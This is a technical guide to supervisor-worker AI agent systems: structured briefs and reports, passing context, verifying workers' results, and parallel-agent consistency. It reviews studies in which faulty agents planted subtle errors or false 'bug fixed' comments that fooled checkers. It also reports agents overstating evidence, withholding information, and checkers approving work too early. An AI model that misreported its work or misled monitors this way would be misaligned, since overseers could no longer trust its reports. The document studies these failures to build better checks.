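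Telling both agents that the supervisor will see only the worker's report does not stop facts from being lost. In the bank cases of *Governance at the Boundary* (2026), the supervisor is told "you see only that report, not what it saw or did", and the worker is told that the report "is all they will receive from you". Even so, *Signed but Not Safe* (Chen, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) reports that the loss of facts relevant to the bank's policy rose from 0% with a single agent to 85% with a supervisor and workers based on a 32-billion-parameter model. It is more reliable to give each kind of fact a fixed place in the brief, so that a missing one is visible.

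### The parts of a brief

Anthropic recommends that every brief contain an objective, an output format, guidance on tools and sources, and clear boundaries. The *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026) adds success criteria and a point at which the worker should stop and report its uncertainty. Course slides from UT Austin include a filled-in brief for finding a software fault, in which the worker must stop after finding one testable cause or after 12 minutes. The brief must also contain the facts already established, such as error messages and earlier decisions.

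Here is a bad brief for the device worker: "The customer's thermostat keeps losing its wifi connection. Please fix it." The worker finds two thermostats on the account and picks the newer one, a replacement that has not arrived yet. That device has never been online, so the worker reports that the customer still has to set it up. This is a reasonable answer to the brief, but it does not help the customer. The word "fix" might also lead the worker to reset a device when it should only diagnose it.

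A good brief rules out both mistakes.

| Part | Text of the brief |
|---|---|
| Goal | Find out why thermostat TH-20417 keeps losing its wifi connection, and name one step the customer can take. |
| Known facts | The customer writes: "the old one keeps losing its wifi connection." The customer has restarted the router. The account also lists a replacement, TH-31190, which has not arrived. |
| Unknown | Whether the customer has changed the router or its password. |
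| Sources and tools | Connection logs for the last 14 days, the connection test, the knowledge base. |
| Limits | Do not reset the device or change its settings. Do not promise a repair, a refund or a replacement. |
| Form of the report | Cause, evidence, confidence, what you did not check, and instructions the customer can follow. |
| When to stop | After one cause that the logs support, or after six tool calls. If the logs are missing, report that. |

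Including the customer's own words may help the worker notice if the supervisor has misread them. The line for unknown facts discourages the supervisor from guessing. Software can insert the serial numbers from the database so the model doesn't have to copy them.

Fixed fields matter more when a supervisor briefs several workers at once. *PerspectiveGap* (2026) had 27 models write instructions for teams of agents. One team had two very similar handoff instructions. The models sent these to a role that should not have had them in 23.7% and 26.6% of cases, respectively, and left them out in 7.6% and 9.6%. A billing worker that receives the device worker's instructions may start diagnosing the wifi fault.

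Some tasks do not justify writing a brief for a worker. Anthropic's *How and when to use subagents in Claude Code* recommends keeping small tasks and chains of dependent steps in the main conversation. If the customer only asks whether the thermostat is online, the supervisor should have a lookup tool and use it directly.

### Anthropic's research system

Anthropic found that vague briefs led workers to duplicate each other's work while it was building the research system it described in June 2025. The lead agent starts three to five workers at once, and each worker often makes three or more tool calls in parallel. At first, the lead agent wrote briefs as short as "research the semiconductor shortage". One worker then investigated the 2021 shortage of car chips while two others both researched 2025 supply chains. Early versions also started 50 workers for simple questions and kept searching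 for sources that did not exist.

Anthropic changed the lead agent's instructions so that it wrote detailed briefs with the four parts listed above. BubbleBrain's Chinese article *深度解密Anthropic多智能体系统背后的原理及提示词工程* reproduces a longer semiconductor brief from these instructions. The brief tells the worker to prefer original sources to news aggregators and to cover current bottlenecks, new factories, geopolitical factors and forecasts of when supply will meet demand.

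The lead agent also received rules for how much effort to spend. Finding a simple fact needs one agent making 3 to 10 tool calls, a comparison needs two to four workers making 10 to 15 calls each, and complex research may need more than ten workers. To find problems in the agents' behavior, Anthropic's engineers watched them work step by step. They began with about 20 test questions because early changes to the instructions could have large effects, such as raising success from 30% to 80%.

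On Anthropic's internal research test, the system with Claude Opus 4 as lead agent and Claude Sonnet 4 workers did 90.2% better than Opus 4 alone. One task was to find all the board members of the information technology companies in the S&P 500. The system divided the companies among workers and succeeded, while the single agent searched one after another and failed. Anthropic's multi-agent systems typically use nearly four times as many tokens as its single agents, and token use alone explained 80% of the variation in performance on BrowseComp, a test of finding obscure facts on the web. The 90.2% gain therefore probably comes from both dividing the work and using more tokens. It is also unclear how much the better briefs contributed, because Anthropic published no scores from before and after that change.

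### How much context to pass on

A supervisor could avoid leaving facts out by giving each worker the whole conversation. Anthropic's software for building agents offers this as a "fork", a worker that starts with a copy of the conversation so far. But the worker's context then includes all the irrelevant material that separate contexts were meant to exclude.

The supervisor in *AORCHESTRA* (Ruan, Xu and colleagues, 2026) can only delegate or finish. When it delegates, it creates a new worker by choosing an instruction, a selection of context, a set of tools and a model. In an experiment on 50 questions from GAIA, a test of general assistants, the researchers changed only the context that workers received.

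| Context passed to the worker | Easy questions (19) | Medium (27) | Hard (4) | Published average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 17 | 22 | 3 | 86% |
| Everything the supervisor had | 18 | 21 | 3 | 84% |
| What the supervisor selected | 19 | 24 | 3 | 96% |

Converting the published percentages for each level into correct answers gives totals of 42, 42 and 46 out of 50, or 84%, 84% and 92%. These do not match the published averages. The selected context still did best, but by four to six questions, which could be chance. The standard worker instructions also included the user's original question, so the workers without context probably still received the overall goal.

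Passing selected findings from earlier workers to later ones can help, as it did with a question about how many of twelve Chinese zodiac figures in a museum exhibition had a visible hand. The supervisor's first brief included catalogue numbers that the model had recalled wrongly. The worker reported that they belonged to unrelated drawings, and the second brief told the next worker not to use them. The fifth worker ran out of time but found that the snake's hands were hidden in its sleeves, and the supervisor included this in the sixth brief. The system gave the correct answer, 11, after ten attempts that cost $3.06 in total.

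Across all 165 GAIA questions, AOrchestra scored 80.0% with Gemini 3 Flash, while the best of the other systems using the same model scored 66.1%. But with DeepSeek-V3.2, a simple programming agent repaired 84% of software faults and AOrchestra repaired 76%. AOrchestra also cost $0.79 per GAIA question, compared with $0.07 for a plain single agent that scored 49.1%.

Ruan and colleagues also tested whether a model can learn to supervise. With the small model Qwen3-8B as supervisor and Gemini 3 Flash as the workers, the system scored 57.0%. After they trained the supervisor on about 2,000 examples of good delegation, the system scored 68.5% with the same workers. Part of the gain came from the trained supervisor making 56% more attempts, and the cost nearly doubled.

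Context can also come from earlier workers. In *Multi-agent Autoformalization of Tensor Network Theory* (2026), a supervisor directs agents that turn mathematics into proofs a computer can check. The supervisor can attach files of notes to a worker's brief, such as a list of statements known to be false, with counterexamples. It can also attach a scouting worker's memo of useful existing theorems, so that the next worker does not have to repeat the search.

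### The parts of a report

A bad report from the device worker might read, "The thermostat has a weak signal. The customer should move it closer to the router." The supervisor cannot tell whether the worker measured the signal or guessed that it was weak after the connection test failed. A good report states the result separately from the evidence for it.

| Part | Text of the report |
|---|---|
| Result | The thermostat loses its connection when the router changes its wifi channel at night. |
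| Evidence | 11 of the last 12 disconnections came within a minute of a channel change. The full log is in `logs/TH-20417`. |
| Uncertainty | The channel change is the likely cause. One disconnection, on Wednesday afternoon, remains unexplained. |
| Not done | The connection test timed out twice, so the signal strength is unknown. |
| For the customer | Four steps for setting the router to a fixed channel. |

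The supervisor uses the line for unfinished work to decide whether to send another worker, ask the customer, or answer with what it has. On Terminal-Bench, AOrchestra's workers must end by reporting a status of "done" or "partial", the steps that worked, and each failed attempt with the reason it failed. The next worker can then repeat the steps that worked and avoid the failed attempts.

Software should add to a worker's report whatever it can record reliably. Anthropic's software marks a worker's output as partial when the worker reaches its turn limit, so the supervisor knows that the run is unfinished. The thermostat company can likewise attach a list of failed tool calls to every report. This is safer than asking workers to mention failed calls, which made little difference in experiments by Stojanovska and colleagues. Detecting a false conclusion still requires a separate check.

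### Free text, fixed fields and files

A worker can report the same result in three forms. *MAS-PromptBench* (2026) gives the example of a worker that has found that two film directors were both American. In free text, the worker writes a short paragraph, and the next agent has to pick out the important facts. In a semi-structured message, labels mark the status, the evidence, the confidence and the next step. The structured version puts the same information into JSON, a format of named fields that software can read.

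| Form | What the device worker returns | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Free text | A paragraph about the cause | Nothing shows that a fact is missing |
| Fixed fields | Cause, evidence, confidence, work not done | The worker can fill a field with a guess |
| File and summary | The cause and the location of the saved log | The supervisor may never open the file |

Fixed fields let software reject a report that has no evidence or leaves out the failed test, but they do not make the content correct. Chen and colleagues cite an earlier study of privacy rules in which JSON did not reliably work better than free text. In their own test, a supervisor passed a user's requirements to two workers and to a third agent that made the final decision. The supervisor used either ordinary JSON or a stricter form in which it quoted each requirement word for word and added a rule that software could check.

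When nobody tampered with the messages, gpt-oss-20b made decisions that broke a requirement in 2.8% of cases with JSON and 11.1% with the stricter form. For gemma-4-12b, the rates were 8.3% and 16.7%. Chen and colleagues did not test whether these differences were larger than chance, but the stricter form did not reduce violations for either model. In the runs with a third model, Qwen3-8B, a perfect list of requirements removed all the remaining violations, so those errors came from the supervisor's reading of the request. The accuracy of a "known facts" field in a brief likewise depends on what the supervisor writes in it.

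Long results are better saved to files than returned in full. Anthropic advises that workers save outputs such as code, reports and charts to outside storage and return a short reference. This avoids the distortion that comes from passing results between agents, which it calls a "game of telephone", and saves the tokens needed to copy the text. *Trustworthy Execution of Industrial Agents* (2026) describes a stricter design for engineering work, in which a handoff record refers to stored evidence and lists unresolved items. Messages between agents cannot change the stored facts, and the receiving agent must check the evidence again before using it.

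For the thermostat company, the best choice is probably a short report with fixed fields and a reference to the log. The supervisor reads a few hundred tokens and can open the log if the customer disputes the cause. The report has to contain enough for the supervisor to tell when to open the log, because storing the full record did not by itself help the agents in Salle and colleagues' experiments on shortened contexts.

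### Failures that better instructions did not cure

If vague briefs cause errors, the obvious remedy is to improve the supervisor's instructions, which *MULTILOOP* (Gottesman, Yona and colleagues, 2026) automated. The researchers started with a supervisor that sent search tasks to workers, all based on Gemini 3 Flash. Over ten rounds, a programming agent repeatedly read the records of ten difficult questions, looked for the causes of failure, and edited the system. They then tested the edited system on 890 other questions, counting an answer as correct only if it included every correct item and no wrong ones.

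| System | Fully correct answers |
|---|---|
| Single agent | 68.7% |
| Single agent after editing | 65.5% |
| Supervisor and workers | 67.3% |
| Supervisor and workers, instructions edited | 64.6% |
| Supervisor and workers, instructions, tools and code edited | 71.9% |

Each score has a margin of error of about two points. Editing only the instructions did not help and may have lowered the score. The supervisor started fewer workers, but each worked longer, and 46% of them reached their 30-step limit, up from 19%. The fully edited system scored highest, but its workers took 250 steps per question instead of 152, and average cost rose from $4.25 to $7.15. Gottesman and colleagues acknowledge that part of the gain may come from the extra computation.

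They sorted the failures into seven types and counted how many of the ten training questions showed each type at least once.

- **Bad orchestration:** the supervisor runs dependent tasks in parallel, writes overly broad briefs, starts redundant workers, or keeps checking when it should answer.
- **Ineffective tool use:** an agent picks the wrong tool for a document or does not carry out the call it planned.
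- **Scope drift:** an agent forgets a condition in the question.
- **Wrong criterion:** an agent finds the right source but uses, for example, the wrong year.
- **Misread output:** an agent takes the wrong value from the right page.
- **Dependency errors:** the system fails to connect correct results from different sources or workers.
- **Poor final answer:** the answer is long when the question requires a short one.

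At the start, the most common failures were bad orchestration, ineffective tool use and poor final answers. The best version had fewer poor final answers, dependency errors and cases of scope drift. Bad orchestration and ineffective tool use did not decline, despite new instructions to split up complex questions, write highly specific briefs and choose suitable tools. These counts are rough because they come from ten questions, all of which every unedited system had failed.

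Individual cases did improve. One question asked for a part number for the most expensive 2020 Toyota SUV with the same battery type as another model. The original supervisor sent workers to look up parts for several SUVs it guessed might qualify. The edited one first asked which battery type the other model had. In two other cases, however, the edited supervisor got stuck in long rounds of checking and lost an answer it had previously got right.

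The programming agent added a tool for downloading files but never changed how workers reported to the supervisor. When one part of a case depends on another, the company's software can enforce the order. This is more reliable than giving the supervisor an instruction it may not follow.

### When to pass an answer on unchanged

Each time an agent rewrites a result, it may change a fact, as with the paraphrased replies in Fu-Hinthorn's retail tests. Anthropic's documentation warns that the main agent may summarize a worker's report, and advises developers to add an instruction if they want it word for word. Using software to copy the text is safer than relying on that instruction.

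Supervisors can also distrust correct answers. Stojanovska and colleagues describe a case in which a worker correctly reported that a book came out in 2016, but the supervisor decided the worker was wrong because it remembered 2022. They found that supervisors made this mistake with only 0.2% to 0.3% of correct answers. More often, the supervisor sent the same question out again, after 6.4% of correct answers on older facts and 8.8% on newer ones. This wasted work even when it did no harm.

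The supervisor should pass on a worker's text unchanged when one worker has answered the whole question, or when the exact wording matters, as with amounts, dates, warranty conditions and repair steps. It should write its own text when it has to combine several reports, when they conflict, or when a report contains internal details such as log entries. Forwarding works only if the worker's text is suitable for the customer, so the brief must ask for that.

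The thermostat customer needs both. The supervisor writes about the parcel and the double charge, and the software inserts the four router steps exactly as the device worker wrote them. If a step looks wrong, the supervisor returns it to the worker with the reason instead of editing it, because the worker has read the logs. The supervisor may know something the worker does not, such as that the replacement will arrive tomorrow. It can add this before the steps so that the customer can decide whether to bother with them.

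## Checking workers' results before combining them

The software copies the device worker's four router steps into the reply word for word, so any mistake in them reaches the customer. If the worker read the log of thermostat TH-20471 instead of TH-20417, the steps would look just as sensible, and the supervisor would have no reason to doubt them unless something compared the report with the facts.

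There are three ways to make that comparison before using a report.

| Check | In the thermostat case | Errors it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Compare the reports | The orders report lists one shipment and the billing report mentions two | Mistakes that all the workers share |
| Test against the source | Software reopens the log and counts the disconnections | Sources that the worker never opened |
| Rerun the work | Another device worker gets the same brief | Mistakes in the brief itself |

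If a report fails the check, the supervisor rejects it and can then return the work with the reason, give it to another worker, ask the customer, or pass the case to a person.

A supervisor can also spread errors. It may accept a false report and base its reply on it. It may divide the task badly, so that a billing worker decides on a refund without the shipping records. Or it may put the same mistaken premise into every brief. If the supervisor wrongly tells all its workers that the company shipped one thermostat, the orders worker may stop searching after finding one parcel, and the billing worker will call the second charge a duplicate. Their reports then agree, so comparing them seems to confirm the mistake.

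### How many errors get through

Let each of n workers return a wrong report with probability e, independently of the others, and let the check catch a share c of the wrong reports. If every rejected report comes back correct, the chance that at least one error reaches the reply is

P = 1 − (1 − e(1 − c))ⁿ.

Suppose each of the three workers in the thermostat company's original design is wrong 10% of the time. Without a check, at least one error gets through in 1 − 0.9³ = 27% of cases. A check that catches 60% of errors leaves each worker wrong 4% of the time, which lowers the 27% to 11.5%. If the check catches only 20% of errors, because the checker runs on the same model as the workers and has the same blind spots, at least one gets through in 22% of cases.

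The benefit of checking also depends on how often the second attempt is right. The cause of the first failure, such as a missing log or a vague brief, is often still there. If half of the redone reports are wrong again and nobody checks them, each worker is still wrong 7% of the time with the better check, and an error gets through in 19.6% of cases.

Checks also reject correct work. Of 100 reports, 10 are wrong, and the better check flags six of them. If it also flags one in ten of the 90 correct reports, the supervisor sends back 15 reports, nine of which were correct. The one-in-ten rate is plausible because Stojanovska and colleagues' supervisors resent correctly answered questions almost as often.

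The formula leaves out the supervisor's own mistakes. If the supervisor misreads the customer in 5% of cases, and the check compares the reports only with the briefs, the error rate rises from 11.5% to 16%. Even a perfect check against the briefs would miss the supervisor's misreadings. Finding them requires going back to the customer's own words.

Kim and colleagues' error amplification figures of 17.2 and 4.4 measure extra work rather than wrong results, so they cannot replace these illustrative figures. The formula also applies to a single agent that handles three parts and has its work checked at the end. Checking is therefore a reason to review the work, but it favors a supervisor only if separate reports are easier to check than one agent's record.

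### Reports that overstate the evidence

The software attaches a list of failed tool calls to each report, so the supervisor can see what blocked a worker even if the worker does not mention it. The list does not show whether a worker overstated its findings. The device worker might report that the router's channel changes "cause" the disconnections when it found only two that coincided, and a supervisor that read only the report would pass on the exaggeration. Checking the number behind the claim can catch this. If the report says that 11 of 12 disconnections came within a minute of a channel change, a short program can recount them from the saved log.

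### When the supervisor takes a report as true

*BOAD* (Xu, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) shows both what a hierarchy of agents can gain and how a worker's bad report can undo that gain. The researchers built systems in which a supervisor directs workers to repair faults in real software, with a 36-billion-parameter model in every role. They searched for useful workers instead of designing them by hand. In each of 20 rounds, a program picked three candidates from a growing library, favoring those with good results or few trials, and ran them under a supervisor on 12 practice tasks. Another model then read the records and judged whether each worker had helped.

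| System | SWE-bench Verified (500 tasks) | SWE-bench Live (300 newer tasks) |
|---|---|---|
| Single agent | 49.8% | 12.3% |
| Single agent, instructions optimized | not reported | 16.3% |
| Supervisor, workers designed by hand | 47.4% | 14.0% |
| Supervisor, two workers from the search | 53.2% | 20.0% |

Better instructions for the single agent account for about half of the gain on the newer tasks. The remaining difference is 11 tasks out of 300, some of which could be due to chance. Teams of one, three, four and five workers scored between 13.7% and 16.7%. If Xu and colleagues chose two workers after seeing these results, the two-worker score of 20.0% is also slightly inflated.

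In the runs where one design succeeded and the other failed, the single agent often wrote very long patches, with new tests and edits unrelated to the fault. The supervisor system's patches were shorter and stayed close to the fault. When a repair needed changes in several places, the supervisor system also found more of those places, because one worker searched the code thoroughly before any agent edited it.

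In a minority of cases, the supervisor system failed where the single agent succeeded. A worker had marked only part of the faulty code or misunderstood the problem, and the supervisor accepted the worker's output as fact, so every later step built on the mistake. No step in the system checked the workers' outputs. Xu and colleagues suggest light checks, such as having two workers locate the fault separately and comparing the results, but did not test them.

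*Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes a forecasting system in which one question passed through a chain of agents, and the later agents gave a confident probability without checking whether the evidence they had received had any substance. On another question, agents criticized each other's answers and persuaded the one agent with the correct view to abandon it. Letting workers discuss their reports is therefore not a safe substitute for checking the reports against a source.

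Judging workers by the whole team's success can also hide a poor worker's errors if the others correct them. Xu and colleagues' system repaired 15.3% of the newer faults when they chose its two workers by the success rate of the runs each had taken part in, compared with 20.0% when they chose them by judged helpfulness. The thermostat company should likewise score the device worker's reports separately from whether the cases are resolved.

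### Experiments with planted errors

Huang, Zhou and colleagues (2024), in *On the Resilience of LLM-Based Multi-Agent Collaboration with Faulty Agents*, tested how well different arrangements withstand a bad worker by making one agent faulty and measuring how far the system's score fell. Either a model rewrote the agent's instructions so that it did its usual job but made errors that were hard to notice, or a program intercepted the agent's messages and inserted errors into a fifth of the lines. The tasks were writing short programs, solving trick arithmetic questions, translating, and judging which of two texts was better.

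The researchers tested six systems, two for each arrangement, with GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o. Average scores fell by 23.7% in linear systems, where each agent passes its work to the next, by 10.5% in flat systems, where agents talk as equals, and by 5.5% in hierarchical systems, where one agent sits above others who talk to each other. This order held for both models and both kinds of fault. The size of the hierarchical drop is less certain because the paper's conclusion gives it as 12.1% and 9.2% for the two methods, which cannot average 5.5%.

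The hierarchical systems differed from the thermostat company's. One had two debaters and a judge, and the other had several agents discussing a solution. Huang and colleagues attribute the resilience to the higher agent seeing several versions of the same answer. A supervisor that gives each worker a different part of the task sees only one version of each part, so it can't compare a bad report with another unless it assigns a second worker to the same part.

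Faults did more damage in agents that gave instructions than in agents that followed them. A two-agent programming system scored 25.3 when the agent giving instructions was faulty and 29.3 when the agent following them was. A simulated software company scored 22.0 with a faulty product manager and 26.8 with a faulty programmer. The supervisor's briefs should therefore be checked at least as carefully as the workers' reports.

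Logic errors did more harm than syntax errors, which models spot easily. A false statement next to the work could also keep the systems from noticing an error. They found a bug when the program had no comments, but accepted the same program when a comment falsely described the bug as fixed. A device report that opens with "confirmed by the connection test" could mislead a supervisor in the same way, even if the test timed out.

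Huang and colleagues also tried two repairs. One instructed every agent to challenge what it received, and the other added an inspector agent that read and corrected every message. The study's most useful results are for a team of an analyst, a programmer and a tester on 164 programming problems.

| Problems solved | No extra check | Challenge instruction | Inspector | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
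| No planted errors | 76.2% | 74.6% | 76.4% | 76.8% |
| Programmer made faulty | 43.3% | 70.7% | 74.4% | 75.0% |
| Errors inserted into messages | 40.9% | 72.0% | 67.7% | 73.8% |

With both repairs, the team recovered 96.4% of the performance it had lost to the faulty programmer. But when the researchers planted no errors, the team still failed on 23.8% of the problems, and the two repairs together lowered this only to 23.2%, a difference of about one problem. The checks caught nearly all the planted errors but almost none of the team's own, probably because a planted error clashes with the surrounding work, while a model's own error comes from a misunderstanding that a checker based on the same model shares.

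Obvious errors can even help. In one case, an agent noticed an inserted error and asked for a correction, and the rewrite also removed an older mistake that nobody had spotted. This is some evidence for rerunning work when a report contains a visible error, because there may be others.

### Blind trust

Jia, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *MAS-FIRE*, planted 15 kinds of fault in three systems, using GPT-5 and DeepSeek-V3, the weaker of the two. MetaGPT writes programs in a fixed sequence of roles. Table-Critic answers questions about tables, and a judge in it returns faulty reasoning for correction. In Camel, one agent instructs another, here in a simulated online shop. The robustness score is the share of tasks solved before the fault that the system still solves with it:

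robustness = (tasks solved with the fault) / (tasks solved without it).

Even a score of 90% may mean that the fault did no harm, because some tasks would also fail in an ordinary second run.

| Planted fault | MetaGPT | Table-Critic |
|---|---|---|
| A plan that cannot work | 43.8–55.9% | over 89% |
| An agent with two conflicting roles | 24.0–31.7% | 79.3–91.1% |
| Contradictory or vague user instructions | at most 13.7% | 16.7–40.5% |
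| An agent told to trust another blindly | 0% | 6.3% with GPT-5, 70.6% with DeepSeek-V3 |

The judge in Table-Critic seems to account for most of the difference between the table's top two rows, though the two systems also did different tasks, so the comparison doesn't isolate the judge's effect. The judge helped much less when the user's instructions were at fault, presumably because it checked the answer against the same bad instructions. Some agents noticed a contradiction but had no way to ask about it, whereas the thermostat supervisor can ask the customer.

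For the blind-trust test, Jia and colleagues told the judge to accept everything the answering agent wrote, then put errors into that agent's reasoning. GPT-5 obeyed and approved nearly all of the flawed reasoning, while DeepSeek-V3 often ignored the instruction and sent the work back. Better instruction-following made the stronger model more likely to approve errors here, but there is no reason to expect it to ignore an instruction to check. A sentence such as "the device worker is the expert on device faults" may come close to telling a supervisor to trust workers blindly, though no company would do so explicitly.

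Ordinary code handled the simplest faults best. MetaGPT's software filtered out every duplicated, circular or misdirected message, and the system kept over 93% of its successes. In all three systems, automatic retries fixed every badly formed or misdirected tool call they detected. These checks did not catch correctly formatted false statements. When its messages contained invented facts, MetaGPT kept 45.3% of its successes with GPT-5 and 23.3% with DeepSeek-V3.

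### Where checking fails in ordinary runs

Planted faults show how a system reacts to an error but not which errors are common. *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* (Cemri, Pan and colleagues, 2025) used records of real runs. Six expert annotators read runs of seven popular systems and sorted the failures into 14 kinds, known as the MAST taxonomy. A model, whose labels were 94% accurate against the experts', then applied the categories to more than 1,600 records. The systems failed on 41% to 87% of their tasks. *Getting Up to Speed on Multi-Agent Systems, Part 4* (Meiklejohn, 2026) lists how often each kind of failure occurred.

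| Category | Kinds of failure and their share of all failures |
|---|---|
| System design (44%) | Repeating steps 15.7%, not recognizing when to stop 12.4%, disobeying the task 11.8%, losing the conversation history 2.8%, disobeying the role 1.5% |
| Coordination between agents (32%) | Acting against its own reasoning 13.2%, drifting off the task 7.4%, not asking for clarification 6.8%, restarting the conversation 2.2%, ignoring another agent's input 1.9%, withholding information 0.85% |
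| Checking the result (24%) | Wrong check 9.1%, missing or incomplete check 8.2%, stopping too early 6.2% |

Wrong checks are slightly more common than missing ones, so adding a checker is not enough. The systems with an explicit checker had fewer failures overall, according to Meiklejohn's summary, and a check of the overall goal improved results by 15.6%. In the thermostat case, this means checking whether the customer now has a parcel date, a correct bill and a working device. Checking only that every report has its fields filled in would miss a polite reply that solves none of the customer's problems.

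A single agent can also have many of these failures, such as repeating steps, drifting off the task or stopping too early. By their descriptions, only disobeying a role, ignoring another agent and withholding information are clearly specific to teams, and together they make up about 4% of the total. Cemri and colleagues' categories are therefore a good checklist for either design, but their shares don't measure how many failures a supervisor adds. Withholding may also be more common than its 0.85% share suggests, because it is hard to tell from the record what an agent should have written.

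A failed run usually contains several errors, and one often leads to another. *EDGE* (Hou, Pitre and colleagues, 2026) first identifies which kinds of error tend to come before which others. A model then repairs the earlier error in a recorded run, and the agents' reasoning continues from that point with all tool results kept fixed. If the later error disappears, *EDGE* counts the earlier one as its cause. A company can use the same method on a failed case to check whether a bad brief led to the bad report.

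Models have difficulty finding errors. When Hou and colleagues gave the open model gpt-oss-120b records of failed runs on GAIA, it scored 4.6 out of 100 for naming both the kind of error and the step where it began. Telling the model which errors tend to follow which raised the score to 9.5. A checker has an easier job because it only has to recognize that something is wrong, but these scores are still a reason to give the checker a short list of testable claims instead of the whole record.

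### Checks while the work is going on

A check on a worker's final report comes after the worker has used its steps. *Stop Wasting Your Tokens* (Lin, Chen and colleagues, 2025) presents SupervisorAgent, which monitors the other agents during a run. It does not divide the task, so it can be added to a supervisor-worker system but cannot replace the supervisor.

Calling a model after every step would cost too much, so SupervisorAgent uses simple rules to decide when to step in. It does so after an explicit error from a tool or program, a wasteful pattern such as repeatedly scrolling down a page, or a very long tool result. It then reads the overall task and the agent's own task and recent steps, and picks one of four actions.

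- **Approve:** the agent continues, because the repetition is useful.
- **Guide:** SupervisorAgent adds a short hint to the tool result.
- **Correct:** it replaces the tool result with a cleaned or corrected version.
- **Verify:** it starts another agent to check a fact or find the cause of an error.

With GPT-4.1, the underlying system solved 84 of 165 GAIA questions both with and without SupervisorAgent. Adding SupervisorAgent reduced tokens per question by 29.7%, from about 528,000 to 371,000, counting the tokens SupervisorAgent itself used. Its checks added less than a minute and a half per question. On five other tests, accuracy rose slightly on three and fell slightly on two.

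The savings came mainly from shortening tool results. Without this shortening, token use fell by only 16%. The system solved 79 questions without error correction and 80 without guidance. Lin, Chen and colleagues conclude that both functions are necessary for accuracy, but differences of four or five questions could be due to chance.

SupervisorAgent mainly made the work cheaper, not more accurate, because its triggers are error messages, repetition and long outputs. A short, fluent false report sets off none of them. The call statuses in Yuan and colleagues' system have the same limit, since looking up the wrong thermostat still returns "success". Rules like these can catch the device worker's failed connection tests, but they would not stop it from reading the wrong log.

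Correcting a tool result is also risky, because the worker then treats SupervisorAgent's version as the evidence. Lin, Chen and colleagues found that shortening tool results too aggressively hurt performance, because agents use details that look like clutter, such as the marks that show where a page breaks off. The software should keep the original result and check the final report against it.

### A worker that only checks

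The alternative is a worker whose only job is to test finished work. Anthropic recommends this pattern because little information is lost in the handoff. The checker gets the result, the criteria and the tools for testing it, and does not need to know how the result was produced. In Anthropic's example, one agent writes a program and another runs the tests. If any fail, the software adds the checker's findings to the requirements and the first agent tries again. After three failed attempts, the software stops with an error. A support system should hand the case to a person at that point.

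Checkers often approve work too soon, after running one or two tests and seeing them pass. Anthropic calls this the "early victory problem" and considers it the most serious weakness of the pattern.

Several things probably lead checkers to approve work after too few tests. The checker decides when it has finished, and an instruction like "make sure it works" doesn't specify how much testing is enough. After two tests pass, its context contains two successes and often a confident report from the worker, but no record of the tests it skipped, so approval is the most natural way to continue the text. A checker that uses the same model as the worker may also find the worker's mistake reasonable, as the inspector in Huang and colleagues' experiment seems to have done.

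Anthropic recommends instructions that clearly forbid the checker from stopping early. The brief should tell the checker to run the full set of tests, report every failure, and not mark the work as passed until it has run them all. It should also ask for tests of unusual cases and of inputs that ought to fail. For a program, these are inputs it should refuse. For a support case, the company can give the checker a report or reply it already knows to be wrong.

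| Criterion | Test | Should fail |
|---|---|---|
| The diagnosis is for the right device | Compare the serial number in the log with the customer's message and account | The same report with the log of TH-31190, the replacement |
| The log supports the cause | Recount the disconnections near a channel change | A log with disconnections at random times |
| The steps fit the customer's router | Look up the model in the knowledge base | Steps for a different model |
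| The refund is due | Compare the payments with the shipments | An old case with two charges and two shipments |
| Every date and amount has a source | Match each one to a tool result | A reply with an invented delivery date |

For each criterion, the checker should return "passed", "failed" or "not tested", and attach the tool result that proves a pass or failure. The software can reject any "passed" that has no result attached. Without the "not tested" option, a checker will sometimes guess. The result should come from the checker's own tool call, since a checker that rereads the worker's evidence would again approve the log of the wrong thermostat.

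Software can run most of these tests without a model by comparing serial numbers, counting log entries, and matching amounts and dates. Judging whether the steps suit a customer who has already restarted the router requires a model, preferably a different one from the worker's so that the two are less likely to make the same mistakes.

Some work does not need a separate checker. Anthropic writes that stronger supervisors can increasingly judge workers' results themselves. A checker remains useful when the supervisor is a weaker model, when the test needs special tools, or when the company wants a check that nobody can skip. A refund warrants a mandatory check because the company cannot easily get the money back, but a report on whether a thermostat is online does not.

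Before relying on a checker, the company should measure how many errors it catches. It can mix 100 wrong reports from old cases with 100 correct ones and count how many the checker rejects in each group. The errors must be real, because Huang and colleagues' results suggest that invented errors are far easier to catch. If the checker rejects 60 of the 100 wrong reports, its estimated catch rate is 60%, with a margin of error of about ten points either way. If it rejects only 20, the company would gain as much by lowering each worker's error rate from 10% to 8%, for instance with better briefs.

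## Keeping parallel workers consistent

Two workers' reports can each pass every check and still conflict. Suppose the thermostat company had kept its three original workers running in parallel, and the logs show that the old thermostat has a failing wifi chip. The warranty lets the company either repair a faulty device or refund it. The device worker books a repair, while the billing worker reads the complaint and promises to refund the price. Each worker has followed the warranty, but the company has now committed to both a repair and a refund.

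The warranty left a choice open, and each worker made that choice without mentioning it or seeing what the other had chosen. Neither worker invented a fact or misused a tool. The supervisor may notice the conflict when it compares the reports, but the money may already be spent by then.

### Cognition's argument against parallel agents

Inconsistency between parallel workers was the main reason Cognition, the company behind the programming agent Devin, advised against multi-agent systems in June 2025. In *Don't Build Multi-Agents*, Yan (2025) imagines two agents building a clone of the mobile game Flappy Bird, one making the background and the other the bird. The first agent misunderstands its instructions and draws scenery in the style of Super Mario Bros. Yan's first remedy is to show each agent the full record of the earlier agents' work. Even then, the bird and the background may have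 different visual styles, because agents working at the same time can't see each other's choices.

Yan argued that every action carries unstated decisions, and that developers should by default rule out designs in which agents act without seeing each other's decisions. A single agent avoids this problem because it makes all the decisions itself. Yan accepted workers that only answer a question, but doubted that agents could settle their differences by talking. Yan supported the argument with an example, not measurements.

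Cognition has since changed its position on supervisors. In March, its *Devin can now Manage Devins* (2026) announced that a main Devin could divide a large task among other Devins, each on its own virtual machine, then resolve conflicts and combine the results. A month later, Yan (2026), in *Multi-Agents*, still recommended that only one agent make changes while others contribute advice or review. An agent that reviews Devin's code finds an average of two bugs in each proposed set of changes, about 58% of them severe. It works best when it has not seen the coding agent's record. This qualifies the earlier advice to share everything, though agents whose choices must fit together still need to see each other's decisions.

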